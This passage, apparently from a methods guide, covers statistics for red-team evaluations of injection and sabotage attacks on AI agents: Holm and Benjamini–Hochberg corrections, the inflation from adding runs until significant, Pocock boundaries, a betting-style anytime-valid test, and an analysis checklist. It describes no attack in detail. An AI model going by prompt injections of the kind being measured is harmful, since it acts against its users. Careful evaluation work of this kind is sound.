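Five effects are significant under Bonferroni's method, six under Holm's and seven under Benjamini–Hochberg. The seventh is for the model whose results improved under sabotage. Holm's method suits a few main claims, where one false positive would be a serious problem, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through hundreds of injections for candidates to test again.

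The evaluator also has to decide which tests to correct as one set, and should do so before seeing the p-values. For a ranking of ten models, Kotawala distinguishes claims about the nine adjacent pairs from claims about all 45 pairs. Correcting for a larger set of tests requires more data. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons of open models, a Bonferroni correction multiplied the required number of questions by 2.11, and the number of gaps too small for the benchmark to resolve rose from 11 to 14.

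### Adding runs until the result is significant

An evaluator who gets p = 0.08 might run another 50 pairs and test again. If the attack does nothing, each extra test is another chance for a false alarm. With equally spaced tests and a cut-off of 0.05 each time, the overall false-alarm rate is about 8% for two tests, 14% for five and 19% for ten. An evaluator who kept adding pairs and testing forever would eventually get a significant result even from an attack that does nothing. Stopping when the result looks most striking also exaggerates the size of the drop.

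The easiest remedy is to fix the number of pairs in advance. If early stopping would save a lot of money, the evaluator can plan a few looks at the data and use a stricter p-value cut-off at each. Pocock's 1977 method, for instance, uses a cut-off of about 0.016 at each of five looks, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

Anytime-valid tests allow a look after every pair. One simple version works like a series of bets:

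1. Start with one unit of money. Stake half on the attack causing losses and half on it causing gains.
2. At each discordant pair, multiply the first half by 1.6 for a loss and by 0.4 for a gain. Do the opposite with the second half.
3. Declare an effect if the total ever reaches 20 units.

If the attack has no effect, each discordant pair is a fair coin toss and the bets make no money on average. The chance of turning one unit into 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the evaluator continues. This version has less power than a single exact test. It needs eight losses with no gains, or ten losses with one gain, compared with six and eight losses for the single test.

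Kotawala used a more elaborate version to compare adjacent models on MMLU-Pro, and it needed 2.15 times as many questions as a test with a fixed sample size. One gap of 1.88 points had an exact McNemar p-value of 0.00006 but did not pass the stricter standard. That standard makes sense for a public leaderboard that adds models and tests indefinitely. An evaluator who can fix the sample size would be running extra questions to get flexibility that the experiment doesn't need.

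### A checklist for the analysis

Before the first run:

- Write down the outcome, the null hypothesis, the clean counterpart and the exact version of the test.
- Calculate the number of pairs from the expected discordant share, and check that the calculator includes the noise of both conditions.
- List all the comparisons and choose Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg.
- Set a margin if the study may claim that an attack has no meaningful effect.
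- Decide how to treat crashes, retries and exclusions, and when to stop.

During the runs:

- Keep everything except the attack the same, reset the environment each time and randomise which run goes first.
- Use a different seed for each task and repeat, shared within the pair.
- Repeat some clean runs to measure how often outcomes change without an attack.

During the analysis:

- Confirm that every planned pair appears exactly once, and count the missing runs in each condition.
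- Keep tasks that failed when clean, or screen tasks with separate clean runs.
- Use McNemar's test for pass-or-fail results and a sign-flip test for grades.
- For claims about tasks or injections in general, treat repeated seeds and shared injections as clusters.
- Test a defence by comparing the two drops directly.
- Have people label a sample of runs from each condition without knowing which is which.

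In the write-up:

- Give the number of pairs, b and c, and the drop in percentage points with its interval.
- Report every test performed, including those that found nothing.
- Show how far the result would move if all the missing runs had passed or all had failed.
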